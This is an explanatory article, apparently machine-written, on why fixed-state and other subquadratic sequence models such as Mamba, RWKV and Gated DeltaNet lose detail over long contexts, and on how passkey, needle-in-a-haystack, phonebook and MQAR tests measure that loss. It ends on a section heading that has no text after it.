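# Why subquadratic sequence models lose information over long contexts, and how passkey retrieval tests it

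## What are subquadratic sequence models, and how do they remember earlier text?

A subquadratic sequence model is a neural network for text or other sequences whose total computation grows more slowly than the square of the sequence's length. The Transformer, the design behind most large language models, is not subquadratic, because the work of its attention layers roughly quadruples when a document doubles in length. One large family of subquadratic designs, called fixed-state models, replaces attention with a recurrent state, a block of numbers of constant size that the model updates at every token (a word or a piece of a word). Well-known examples are Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet. These models do the same amount of work for the millionth token as for the hundredth, but they are weak at recalling exact details. When prompted for a number that appeared once, tens of thousands of tokens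 earlier, they often return a wrong one. A simple test of this weakness is passkey retrieval, in which a random number is hidden in repetitive filler and the model is asked for it at the end.

Fixed-state layers now appear in very large models as well as small research ones. In July 2026, the company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers have a recurrent state, and the other 24 are attention layers.

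### Attention and the KV cache

An attention layer receives a list of d numbers for each token, where d is the width of the model, and computes three vectors from it. The query serves to look up earlier tokens. The key is the label under which later queries can find this token, and the value is the content that a lookup returns. For the token at position t, the layer takes the dot product of the query q_t with the key k_i of every token so far, exponentiates the results, divides them by their sum, and uses them as weights in an average of the values:

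o_t = Σ_i exp(q_t^T k_i) v_i / Σ_j exp(q_t^T k_j), with i and j running from 1 to t

The softmax exponentiates each dot product and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. (Real layers first divide the dot products by a constant.) Exponentiating magnifies differences between dot products, so a key whose dot product is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. This lets attention pick out one token among a hundred thousand.

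Attention compares every token with every earlier one. A text of N tokens needs about N²/2 dot products, which comes to half a million for 1,000 tokens and five billion for 100,000. While generating text, the model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, since any of them may match the next query. This store, called the KV cache, grows by one entry per token, and the model has to read all of it for each new token. In ordinary multi-head attention, each layer runs several small lookups (heads) in parallel. A token's keys across all heads usually total d numbers, and so do its values, so each layer stores 2d numbers per token.

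### Linear attention

In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) avoided the pairwise comparisons by changing how attention measures similarity. Attention needs a non-negative measure of similarity between a query and a key, and the exponential of their dot product is only one choice. They used φ(q)^T φ(k) instead, where the feature map φ transforms each vector separately. The numerator of the average becomes Σ_i (φ(q_t)^T φ(k_i)) v_i. Because φ(q_t) is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum, leaving Σ_i φ(k_i) v_i^T, which does not depend on the query. The model can keep this sum and add to it as tokens arrive.

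In matrix notation the step is a change of brackets, from (QK^T)V to Q(K^T V). Both orders give the same product. The left one builds a table with N rows and N columns on the way, while the right one builds a matrix whose size depends only on the lengths of the keys and values. Softmax blocks the regrouping because it acts on the N-by-N table before the values come in. Nor can a feature map reproduce the softmax exactly, since the map that corresponds to the exponential has infinitely many dimensions. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a simple positive function instead. Most later models go further and drop both the feature map and the denominator, which leaves

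S_t = S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T

o_t = S_t^T q_t

The matrix S_t is the recurrent state. To write a token into it, the layer multiplies each number of the key by each number of the value and adds the resulting matrix to the state. To read, it multiplies the state by the query. The result is Σ_i (q_t^T k_i) v_i, which is still a mixture of all earlier values, now weighted by plain dot products. If the query equals one stored key of length 1 and every other key is at a right angle to it, the read returns the matching value exactly. Otherwise, some of the other values are mixed into the result. This is called interference, and how fast it builds up depends on the size of the state.

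Unlike softmax attention, the plain sum has neither the exponential, which sharpens the differences between token weights, nor the division that makes those weights add up to one. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Read Everything* that losing the division matters a good deal, because softmax makes the stored tokens compete for a fixed total weight, whereas in the plain sum every past token adds its share and the combined contribution of the others can obscure the one that matters. The state also keeps only a running total of all tokens, while a KV cache stores each token separately.

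### State-space models have the same kind of memory

Mamba comes from a separate line of work on state-space models, which describe a system by a hidden state h that changes at each step with the input x. In the older versions the rule for the change was the same at every step. Mamba made the rule depend on the current token, so that the layer can take in some tokens and pass over others. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, then simplified it into Mamba-2, one head of which computes

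h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

B_t is a column of N numbers and x_t is a row of P numbers, so their product is an N-by-P grid, built the same way as k_t v_t^T. C_t is a row of N numbers used to read the grid. With B_t as the key, x_t as the value, C_t as the query and α_t set to 1, this is linear attention. Dao and Gu proved the general correspondence, in which a state-space model of this form computes the same function as attention without the softmax, provided that the weight between two tokens is also multiplied by the product of all the α values between them. Mamba-2 can therefore use both the recurrence and the pairwise table. During training, it uses the table within short blocks of text, which suits the hardware, and the recurrence to carry information from block to block.

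The number α_t lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the old state before the layer adds the new token. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Mamba-2 ties α_t to how strongly the layer writes that token. The layer computes a positive step size Δ_t from the current token, multiplies B_t by it, and sets α_t = exp(−Δ_t exp(A)), where A is a learned constant. A large step size therefore writes the new token strongly and erases much of the old state, while a step size near zero does almost neither.

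### The forget gate and the delta rule

The multiplier α_t is a forget gate, and it is one of two standard ways to remove old content from the state:

Forget gate: S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T

Delta rule: S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

Here I is the identity matrix and β_t is another number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. At each token, a forget gate weakens all stored items by the same factor, and these reductions compound. With α fixed at 0.999, an item keeps 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and 0.03% after 8,000. The layer can carry a number across a long stretch of filler only if the gate stays extremely close to 1 throughout. This is possible because the gate's value depends on the input.

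The delta rule update can be rewritten as S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t k_t (v_t − r_t)^T, where r_t = S_(t-1)^T k_t is the value the old state returns for the current key. The layer therefore adds only the difference between the new value and the one already stored, scaled by β_t. If the key has length 1, reading it right after the update returns (1 − β_t) r_t + β_t v_t. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical walk-through by the makers of software for running such models, gives the example of a text in which a man lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. Plain linear attention adds the second city to the first, so a question about his home returns a blend of the two. With β_t = 1, the delta rule replaces Beijing with Shanghai. The update doesn't change content stored under keys at right angles to the current one.

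*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) notes that the delta rule alone can correct single associations but cannot clear out stale material in bulk, while a gate on the whole state clears in bulk but less selectively. The main fixed-state models differ largely in how they combine the delta rule and gating. The table gives their updates, mostly in the notation of *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026). Diag(α_t) stands for a separate decay for each row of the state.

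| Model | State update | How old content leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t, A_t diagonal | Each entry of the state decays at its own rate |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T | One decay for the whole head |
| RWKV (version 6) | S_t = Diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T | One decay per row; version 5 has constant decays, version 7 adds an erase step akin to the delta rule |
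| GLA (gated linear attention) | S_t = Diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T | One decay per row |
| DeltaNet | S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | Delta rule only |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | Delta rule and one decay per head |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) Diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T | Delta rule and one decay per row |

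Each of the last three rows is related to the others: KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet if all its row decays are equal, and Gated DeltaNet becomes DeltaNet if its decay is 1. Another variant, Gated DeltaNet-2, splits β_t into separate controls for erasing and writing.

Many of these layers also contain a short convolution that blends each token with the three before it. This matters for recall because recalling a fact from a cue often means returning the token that came after the cue. Without some local mixing, a single layer would store each token's value under that token's own key. Lindqvist and Orvieto point out that the convolution lets one layer shift tokens relative to each other and so link a cue to the token that follows it.

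### Fixed-state, sparse and hybrid models

A model can also reduce computation without using a recurrent state. Sparse attention keeps the softmax and the cache but, as *MARCH* (2026) describes it, restricts each query to a small subset of the stored key-value pairs. Some early versions reduced the computation from N² to N√N or N log N. A token that no query has read for 50,000 steps remains intact in the cache, so a later query can still select it. Sparse attention can miss a passkey by selecting the wrong tokens, but a later query may still find it. A fixed-state model cannot recover information that its updates have erased unless it reads the text again.

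Sparse attention reduces computation, but its cache still grows with the text. Even the computation is not always strictly subquadratic. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a form of sparse attention in which a small scoring network, the indexer, rates every preceding token against the current query, and the main attention reads only the highest-rated ones. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that with 2,048 tokens selected per query, the main attention's computation grows in proportion to the text length L, but the indexer still makes a number of comparisons that grows with L². Each comparison takes much less computation than one in full attention, so the practical gain is still large.

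Sliding-window attention has bounded memory, like a fixed-state model, but it keeps exact keys and values for the most recent tokens, sometimes as few as 128, and drops everything older.

Hybrid models mix fixed-state layers with attention layers. The Qwen3.5 models repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) counts 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. Even one full attention layer keeps a quadratic term in a hybrid's compute, though the term is smaller than in a model that uses full attention throughout. Samba avoids this term by pairing Mamba with sliding-window attention, as *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) notes, but none of its layers can directly access distant tokens. Hybrids can also use sparse attention.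 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and replaces the 24 full attention layers with sparse ones that read up to 2,048 positions per query. A hybrid's passkey score reflects both its attention layers and its recurrent state, and the score alone isn't enough to separate their contributions.

### How large the state is beside the cache

Mamba-2's state is easy to compare with a KV cache because the model's makers always use the same proportions. Chen and colleagues calculate that a layer of width d has 2d/64 heads, each holding a grid of 128 by 64 numbers, so the layer's state holds 256d numbers. Multi-head attention stores 2d numbers per token in a layer of the same width, so the Mamba-2 state holds as many numbers as that layer's KV cache for 128 tokens.

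At 131,072 tokens, the cache of one attention layer is 1,024 times as large as the state. For a width of 2,048, the cache holds about 537 million numbers and the state holds 524,288. This averages to 4,096 numbers per token in the cache and 4 in the state.

This overstates the gap between whole models, because a Mamba-2 model usually has about twice as many of these layers as a Transformer of similar size has attention layers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models that Le and colleagues trained, both of width 2,048, Mamba-2 has 48 layers and the Transformer has 24. Across all layers, the Transformer's cache at 131,072 tokens is then 512 times the size of Mamba-2's state, or roughly 26 gigabytes against 50 megabytes at two bytes per number. Other fixed-state models have smaller states than Mamba-2. The original Mamba's state is an eighth of the size at a similar parameter count, and the linear-attention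 models of Lindqvist and Orvieto hold 128d numbers per layer, as many as a Transformer caches for 64 tokens.

Modern attention layers narrow the gap by shrinking the cache, often by sharing keys and values between heads. In multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K3 uses, each layer stores one short vector per token, from which all heads derive their keys and values. This vector takes about 1.1 kilobytes, according to SGLang, compared with 48 kilobytes for separate keys and values for K3's 96 heads. A saving of that size would cut the per-layer ratio of 1,024 to about 24. On each graphics processor, K3's 69 recurrent layers still take a constant 54 megabytes per request, while the cache for its 24 attention layers grows by 27 kilobytes with every token. The cache therefore matches the recurrent state in size after about 2,000 tokens and reaches 27 gigabytes at a million.

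## How do passkey and needle-in-a-haystack tests work?

Researchers can generate a passkey test of any length, with a known answer that a model has almost no chance of guessing. The tests began as a check on Transformers, which only have to find the passkey in their KV cache. A fixed-state model must also have kept the passkey in its state.

### The original passkey test

Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023), in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers*, introduced the test to evaluate landmark attention, their extension of the Transformer. Landmark attention splits the text into blocks of 50 tokens and puts a special token, the landmark, after each block. The model scores each query against the landmarks and reads only the few blocks whose landmarks score highest, which makes the method a form of sparse attention. Mohtashami and Jaggi fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Transformer with 7 billion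 parameters, on texts of 512 tokens. They wanted to know whether it could then reach a fact tens of thousands of tokens back. In shortened form, with 41827 as the passkey, their prompt looks like this:

```
[Instruction: find and memorize the important information in this
irrelevant text, because a quiz on it will follow.]

The grass is green. The sky is blue. [Three more short sentences,
then all five again, many times over.]

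The pass key is 41827. Remember it. 41827 is the pass key.

[More of the same filler.]

What is the pass key? The pass key is
```

Each text length had 50 trials. In each trial, the passkey was a new random number between 1 and 50,000 at a new random position, and filler before and after it made up the rest of the length. The model then generated up to 100 tokens, and the trial counted as correct if the first integer among them was the passkey.

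Several features of this prompt make the task easy. It contains the number twice and an instruction to remember it, and the filler contains no other numbers. It also ends with the same four words that come before the number in the needle, so a model can succeed by copying what followed those words the first time. This is associative recall, which means returning the item that appeared with a given cue earlier in the text, and here there is only one item to recall.

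The unmodified LLaMA 7B found the passkey in texts up to slightly longer than its training length of 2,048 tokens and failed completely beyond that. The landmark version still found it with high accuracy at 32,000 tokens. Mohtashami and Jaggi point to a known weakness of Transformers, which perform poorly at lengths not included in their training. LLaMA still had the passkey stored, because a full attention layer keeps every token, so a score of zero doesn't always mean that a model has lost the information.

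### Essays as the haystack, and longer keys

In November 2023, Gregory Kamradt replaced the repetitive filler with real prose. Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), a code repository, uses essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack and a sentence about San Francisco as the needle. The procedure has three steps, according to LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, the manual page of an evaluation toolkit that includes the test. The tester puts the needle into a long text, asks the model for it, and repeats this for many depths and text lengths. (Depth is the needle's position as a fraction of the text length, with 0 at the start.)

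The essays make the needle less conspicuous because it is no longer the only sentence that breaks a pattern. But when the needle is a sentence about a famous city, a model might produce a plausible answer from general knowledge, and someone has to decide whether a loosely worded answer counts. A random number avoids both problems, and most later tests went back to numbers.

*∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has a fixed set of 590 passkey examples that average about 122,000 tokens. The examples place the key at 59 evenly spaced positions, with ten examples per position, each with a different five-digit key. The benchmark also includes two harder tasks. The first uses a ten-digit number with runs of repeated digits, such as 9998877762. In the second, the whole text is a list of paired UUIDs (random 32-digit identifiers), and the model has to return the partner of one of them.

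Scores fell as the needles got harder. YaRN-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter Transformer with its context extended to 128,000 tokens, returned 93% of the five-digit keys, 57% of the ten-digit numbers and none of the UUIDs. GPT-4 at the time returned every number of either length and 89% of the UUIDs. On the five-digit passkey task alone, the two models scored within eight points of each other.

### RULER's eight needle tasks

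*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turned these ideas into a standard set of 13 tasks, eight of them needle tests. A typical needle reads "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", though the numbers in the actual tests have seven digits. The word "long-context" is the needle's key and the number is its value. These keys and values are text, unlike the key and value vectors inside an attention layer. Hsieh and colleagues preferred this sentence to Kamradt's because they could easily vary it.

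| Task | Haystack | Needles in the text | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle 1 | Five repeated sentences | One | A 7-digit number |
| Single needle 2 | Essays | One | A 7-digit number |
| Single needle 3 | Essays | One | A UUID |
| Multi-key 1 | Essays | Four, with different keys | The number for one key |
| Multi-key 2 | Other needles only | As many as fit | The number for one key |
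| Multi-key 3 | Other needles only | As many as fit, with UUIDs as keys and values | The UUID for one key |
| Multi-value | Essays | Four, all with the same key | All four numbers |
| Multi-query | Essays | Four, with different keys | All four numbers |

The first task is close to the original passkey test and uses the same five filler sentences. The second corresponds to Kamradt's test. For every task, Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. After the question, the prompt includes the opening words of the answer, called an answer prefix, so the model only has to supply the number. The prefix stops chat models from refusing or giving long explanations. The score is the share of required values that appear in the output, so a model that returns three of the four numbers in the multi-value task scores 75% on that example.

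The first two tasks differ only in the haystack, so comparing them shows the effect of filler. At 128,000 tokens, the 72-billion-parameter Transformer Qwen2 scored 97% with repeated sentences and 56% with essays. Other needles lower scores even more than essays do. In a closer study of the Transformer Yi-34B, Hsieh and colleagues found that filling the haystack with other needles lowered its score by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. The model often returned a value from near the right needle, as if it had located the region but not the exact line. Raising the number of queries from one to eight lowered its score by about 15 points.

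Multi-key tasks are especially demanding for fixed-state models because the question comes at the end. In a single-needle test, the model can store the only number in the text and ignore the rest. With many needles, the question could be about any of them, so the model has to store them all. An attention layer can select the relevant needle after the question appears.

### Phonebook and MQAR

The phonebook task has no filler at all. The model reads a list of names and numbers, and the prompt ends with a question about one entry:

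```
Mara Lind: 604-1938
Tom Okafor: 271-8850
Iris Vance: 935-4172
[...]
What is Tom Okafor's number?
```

In a phonebook test, the model must return one number, such as 271-8850, from a list of entries. Researchers make the test harder by adding more entries instead of the filler used in passkey tests. A model that finds a passkey in a much longer text can fail on a phonebook of a few hundred lines, because every line is a potential answer and the entries resemble one another. In a fixed-state model, the phonebook test directly measures interference between entries.

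Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) removes the language as well. The input is a series of random tokens in which keys and values alternate, followed by some of the keys again. The model has to predict the value that belongs to each:

```
C 4   F 9   A 2   H 7   |   A ?   C ?   H ?   F ?
```

The answers are 2, 4, 7 and 9. The vertical bar is only for the reader. Researchers usually train small models from scratch on MQAR, so poor instruction-following or an unfamiliar prompt can't explain a failure. They can also vary the number of pairs and the size of the state independently. Hsieh and colleagues describe RULER's multi-query task as the same set-up, but its needles are English sentences inside an essay, and the model isn't trained on the task.

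### How much information a needle carries

A choice among M equally likely options carries log₂ M bits of information. The original passkey has 50,000 possible values, which gives 15.6 bits. A five-digit number that can't begin with zero has 90,000 possible values, or 16.5 bits, and a seven-digit number has nine million, or 23.1 bits. A UUID has 32 hexadecimal digits of 4 bits each, for a total of 128 bits, but the standard random type fixes six of them, which leaves 122.

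Sixteen bits is very little, since a single number in the recurrent state takes up that much when stored in two bytes, and a Mamba-2 layer can hold half a million such numbers. RULER's multi-value and multi-query tasks require about 92 bits. A phonebook with 100 seven-digit numbers requires about 2,300 bits, plus whatever the model needs to tell the names apart. The answer to a phonebook question is 23 bits, the same as in RULER's easiest task, so the length of the answer is a poor guide to how much the model had to store.

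### Tests with the same name differ

Many papers report "passkey retrieval" but use different tests, and the most visible difference is the filler text. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, put a five-digit key into natural text, while the original test repeats the same five sentences. For fixed-state models, the choice of filler may favor some update rules over others. The delta rule writes only the difference between a new value and the stored one, so filler repeated many times can add little interference, while an essay keeps supplying new keys and values.

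*StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the linear-attention model GLA on finding a five-digit key in repeated text, and Mamba-2 on finding a seven-digit number in essays. It used different tests because the two models differ so much in recall that a single test might have put one of them close to 0% or 100%. The scores are therefore useful for comparing versions of the same model, but not for comparing GLA with Mamba-2.

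The needle's position also varies. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism*, Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) spaced 20 passkeys evenly from the beginning of the text to the end. The last one is directly before the question, so a model with a very short memory should find only that one and score 5% at any text length. Random positions have the same effect less predictably, because some needles happen to fall near the end.

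Digits can be harder or easier to reproduce depending on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that in ∞Bench, a five-digit key takes two tokens on average and a ten-digit number takes four. Bianchessi and colleagues made every digit a separate token, so their models needed five correct predictions in a row to reproduce a five-digit key. If each prediction were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a model would reproduce a two-token key in 81% of trials and a five-token key in 59%. Real predictions aren't independent, but tokenization alone can still make scores differ for keys with the same number of digits.

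Finally, scoring rules differ in which answers they accept. Suppose the passkey is 41827 and the model writes "4182, or rather 41827". Mohtashami and Jaggi's rule checks only the first integer, so it marks this wrong. RULER's rule checks for the right number anywhere in the output, so it marks this right. A plain substring search would even accept 418275, because it contains the passkey. Exact matching requires the exact digits, but the result depends on how the scorer separates the number from any words around it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new model may need its own prompt and answer parsing. They gave YaRN-Mistral the opening words "The pass key is" and gave the chat models only the question.

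### How many trials a score rests on

A perfect score doesn't imply a perfect model. If a model's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, it gets all of n trials right with probability pⁿ. The usual 95% confidence interval extends down to the value of p at which a perfect result would have a probability of only 2.5%. That value is 0.025^(1/n):

- 50 correct out of 50: 0.025^(1/50) = 0.929, so the true rate could be as low as about 93%.
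- 500 correct out of 500: 0.025^(1/500) = 0.993, so it could be as low as about 99.3%.

The table applies the same formula to the tests described above.

| Test | Positions | Trials per length | Counts as correct | Lowest true rate compatible with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohtashami and Jaggi | Random | 50 | The first integer is the passkey | 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues (∞Bench) | 59, evenly spaced | 590, at one length | Exact match | 99.4% |
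| Hsieh and colleagues (RULER) | No separate scores by depth | 500 | The number appears in the output | 99.3% |
| Bianchessi and colleagues | 20, evenly spaced | 20 | The next five tokens are the digits | 83% |
| Lee and Clark | 10 | 100 | Exact match | 96% |

For a perfect score on the 256 trials per length in Shen and colleagues' study, the lower limit on the true success rate is 98.6%. Similarly, a model that fails all of 50 trials could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

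Scores near 50% are the least certain. If one model gets 30 of 50 trials right (60%) and another gets 35 (70%), the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 9.5 points, so chance could easily produce it. With 500 trials each, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the same difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These standard errors account only for the random choice of keys and positions, not for the wording of the prompt. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did only preliminary checks of how much wording changes the scores.

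### How to read a heatmap

Researchers often show needle results as a heatmap, with text length on one axis, the needle's depth in the text on the other, and each cell colored by accuracy. An early example is *LLM Context Length Testing*, a slide of results for GPT-4 with a 128,000-token context. Most of its cells show 100%, while others show 0% or values between 40% and 85%. Researchers can learn more about the cause of the failures from the positions of the weak cells than from the average accuracy.

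If a model finds needles at every depth up to some text length and at no depth in longer texts, the boundary between success and failure on a plot of length against depth is a straight line. The total length is probably the problem, since the model misses even a needle just before the question. A model that forgets old material produces a curved boundary. Suppose a model can use only the last 8,000 tokens. In a text of L tokens, it finds needles at depths greater than 1 − 8,000/L. It succeeds everywhere at 8,000 tokens, but only in the last half at 16,000, the last quarter at 32,000 and the last eighth at 64,000. With needles spread evenly, its average scores are 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%. A model that finds needles unreliably at every depth could also average 25% at 32,000 tokens. RULER's standard scores can't separate these two cases, because they give one number per length.

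Transformers often show another pattern, failing mostly on information in the middle of the text. Lee and Clark tested a 450-million-parameter Transformer with a training length of 1,024 tokens. In texts of 1,216 tokens, the model retrieved passkeys near the start and end more often than those in between. But on ∞Bench, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between position and accuracy across models.

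Each cell in a heatmap is based on few trials, so a single cell should be read with caution. In a heatmap of the ∞Bench passkey task, one position would have ten trials, and ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 69%. A model with a true rate of 95% at every position would miss at least one of ten trials in about 40% of the cells. Chance alone would therefore produce scattered, slightly imperfect cells, but not a solid block of failures. The heatmap of Bianchessi and colleagues has 55 combinations of length and depth, and their best model, a Transformer with a training length of 512 tokens, fell to 0% in three of them. An extra row and column show the averages, so a reader can check whether one length or one depth accounts for most of the loss.

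A gap in the map can also come from the testing procedure. Zhang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model and joined the two ends. The chatbot Kimi-Chat's accuracy on the UUID task dropped steeply for answers in the middle of the text because those answers had been cut before the model read the text.

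## How have recurrent models of different designs and sizes scored?

The best recent recurrent models find a passkey in repeated filler almost every time, even in texts twice as long as their training length. They do much worse when essays replace the repeated sentences, and usually even worse when the answer is a UUID. Scores from 2023 and 2024 were generally lower, but several of those tests used texts far longer than the models' training length or compared models trained on different data.

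Most of the figures below come from RULER's three single-needle tasks: the passkey task with its repeated filler, the essay task and the UUID task.

### Early results

Zhang and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-4 on ∞Bench's passkey task. It scored 0%, while the four other models they tested scored between 93% and 100%. RWKV-4 was trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, and the test texts were roughly 30 times as long. It produced only unintelligible text, so we can't tell from its score whether the passkey was still in its state. Zhang and colleagues warn in a footnote that the result is not evidence against the architecture, and they didn't run RWKV-4 on the other ∞Bench tasks.

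Hsieh and colleagues compared two recurrent models, RWKV-5 with 7 billion parameters and Mamba with 2.8 billion, against the Transformer Llama2-7B on all 13 RULER tasks. Both trailed Llama2 by large margins at lengths up to 4,000 tokens, and both got significantly worse at 8,000. The results for the two models appear only in a plot, without exact scores. The base version of Llama2-7B averages 79.4% at 4,000 tokens, its training length, and does poorly beyond it. Mamba was at a disadvantage because it had less than half of Llama2's parameters and a training length of 2,000 tokens. RWKV-5 had the same size and training length as Llama2, so its deficit is better evidence about the design, although the two models had different training data.

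*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of Transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, and used the same tokenizer. The Mamba models predicted ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of similar size, so a general weakness at language can't explain their retrieval results.

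In their phonebook test, the prompt contained the list, two worked examples and a question about one name. When the list had 70 or more entries, the smallest Transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). Jelassi and colleagues say in a blog post on the same work that Transformers can outperform Mamba models with ten times more parameters, but the largest Mamba in the paper is a little under seven times the size of the smallest Transformer.

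In another test, the models received two copies of a passage from the web, followed by its first word, and had to write out a third copy without error. Again the smallest Transformer did far better than the largest Mamba. Shuffling the words of the passage, which made it harder to compress, lowered Mamba's accuracy more than Pythia's. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba never copied a shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, the two largest models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. The SQuAD test used only 50 questions, so it is weaker evidence than the phonebook test, which had 640 trials.

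### Eight models from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens

Huang (2024), in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, tested eight models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters on RULER. Mamba-2, a Transformer called Transformer++, and a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention had the same training data and number of parameters. The other five models came from different developers. The table gives the passkey scores in percent and the training lengths Huang assumes.

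| Model | Type | Training length | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Fixed-state | 2K | 66.8 | 71.6 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 with attention | Hybrid | 2K | 58.0 | 36.4 | 43.2 | 18.4 | 0 |
| Transformer++ | Transformer | 2K | 40.4 | 24.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RWKV-6 | Fixed-state | 4K | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54.4 |
| RecurrentGemma | Recurrence and sliding-window attention | 2K | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 24.8 | 10.0 |
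| RecurrentGemma, instruction-tuned | As above | 2K | 100 | 100 | 51.6 | 28.8 | 16.4 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | Transformer | 4K | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, instruction-tuned | Transformer | 4K | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

RWKV-6 did best when the filler was repeated sentences, with a perfect score at its training length of 4,000 tokens and at twice that length, and 54.4% at four times. Its lead depended on that repeated filler. On the essay task, it scored 100% at 2,000 tokens, 53.6% at 4,000 and 9.6% at 16,000. On the UUID task, it fell from 96.4% at 2,000 tokens to 15.2% at 4,000 and 4.4% at 16,000.

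The Transformers' average scores across all 13 RULER tasks fell abruptly. Transformer++ dropped from 36.7% at 2,000 tokens to 0.3% at 4,000, and Sheared-LLaMA from 58.4% at 4,000 to zero at 8,000. RWKV-6 declined gradually, from 37.5% at 4,000 to 23.7% at 8,000 and 13.8% at 16,000. A recurrent model can therefore score higher just because the test is longer than the Transformer's training length. Such a result is weak evidence of which model remembers more, since the Transformer still has the whole text in its cache.

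RecurrentGemma's passkey scores roughly halve each time the text doubles beyond 2,000 tokens, as they would in a model that can use only the last 2,048 tokens. When Huang varied the needle's position at 4,000 tokens, the model found no needles at depths of 0, 20% or 40%, and nearly all of them from 50% onward. It apparently found only needles still inside its attention window, which suggests that its recurrent layers carried none of the older ones forward.

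Training affects some of these scores as much as design does. At 1,000 tokens, which is well within every model's training length, Sheared-LLaMA scored 100% on the passkey task and Transformer++ scored 40.4%, although both are Transformers with 2.7 billion parameters. Mamba-2 scored 66.8% at that length, which is lower than RWKV-6's 100% but higher than the score of Transformer++, which had the same training as Mamba-2.

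The three equally trained models are more useful for comparing designs. With a single needle at 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, Mamba-2 did about as well as Transformer++ or better. Transformer++ did far better when the haystack consisted entirely of other needles, a few dozen at 1,000 tokens, and the model had to return the number from just one. At that length, Transformer++ returned the right number in 60.0% of trials, the hybrid in 17.2% and Mamba-2 in 4.8%. RWKV-6 also did poorly on this task, scoring 20.4% against 95.2% for Sheared-LLaMA. It could keep a few numbers, though, and returned 94.3% of them when essays of the same length contained four needles and it had to return all four numbers.

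### Where in the text Mamba-2 remembered best

Huang also placed the needle at fixed depths and averaged the results over the three single-needle tasks. At 2,000 tokens, Mamba-2 scored 59% with the needle at the very start, 66% at the very end, and 31% to 40% at the depths in between. Forgetting old material, the usual explanation for recurrent models, would have lowered the score at the start most. Transformer++, which keeps every token, showed a similar pattern, with 53% at the start, 23% at a depth of 40%, and 56% at the end. The low scores in the middle may therefore have come from the models' shared training rather than from Mamba-2's state.

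It also came only from the essays. In the essays, Mamba-2 found 46% of the numbers placed at the start, 21% of those in the middle and 65% of those at the end. In repeated sentences it found 82%, 76% and 67%, so the earliest numbers were the easiest to find. This could happen if Mamba-2's forget gate stays close to 1 during predictable filler.

Huang's scores don't support his claim that all eight models are weaker in the middle of the context. At their training lengths, both versions of RecurrentGemma and of Sheared-LLaMA scored above 98% at every depth. RWKV-6 scored 100% at depths of 40% and 60% but 80% at 50%, and gradual memory loss would not produce that dip. At 4,000 tokens, RWKV-6's scores by position average 95%, while its ordinary scores on the three tasks average 56%. Mamba-2 shows the opposite pattern at 2,000 tokens, averaging 43% by position and 65% on the ordinary tasks. The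 scores by position are therefore less reliable than the scores by length.

### Was Mamba-2's training length 2,000 or 8,000 tokens?

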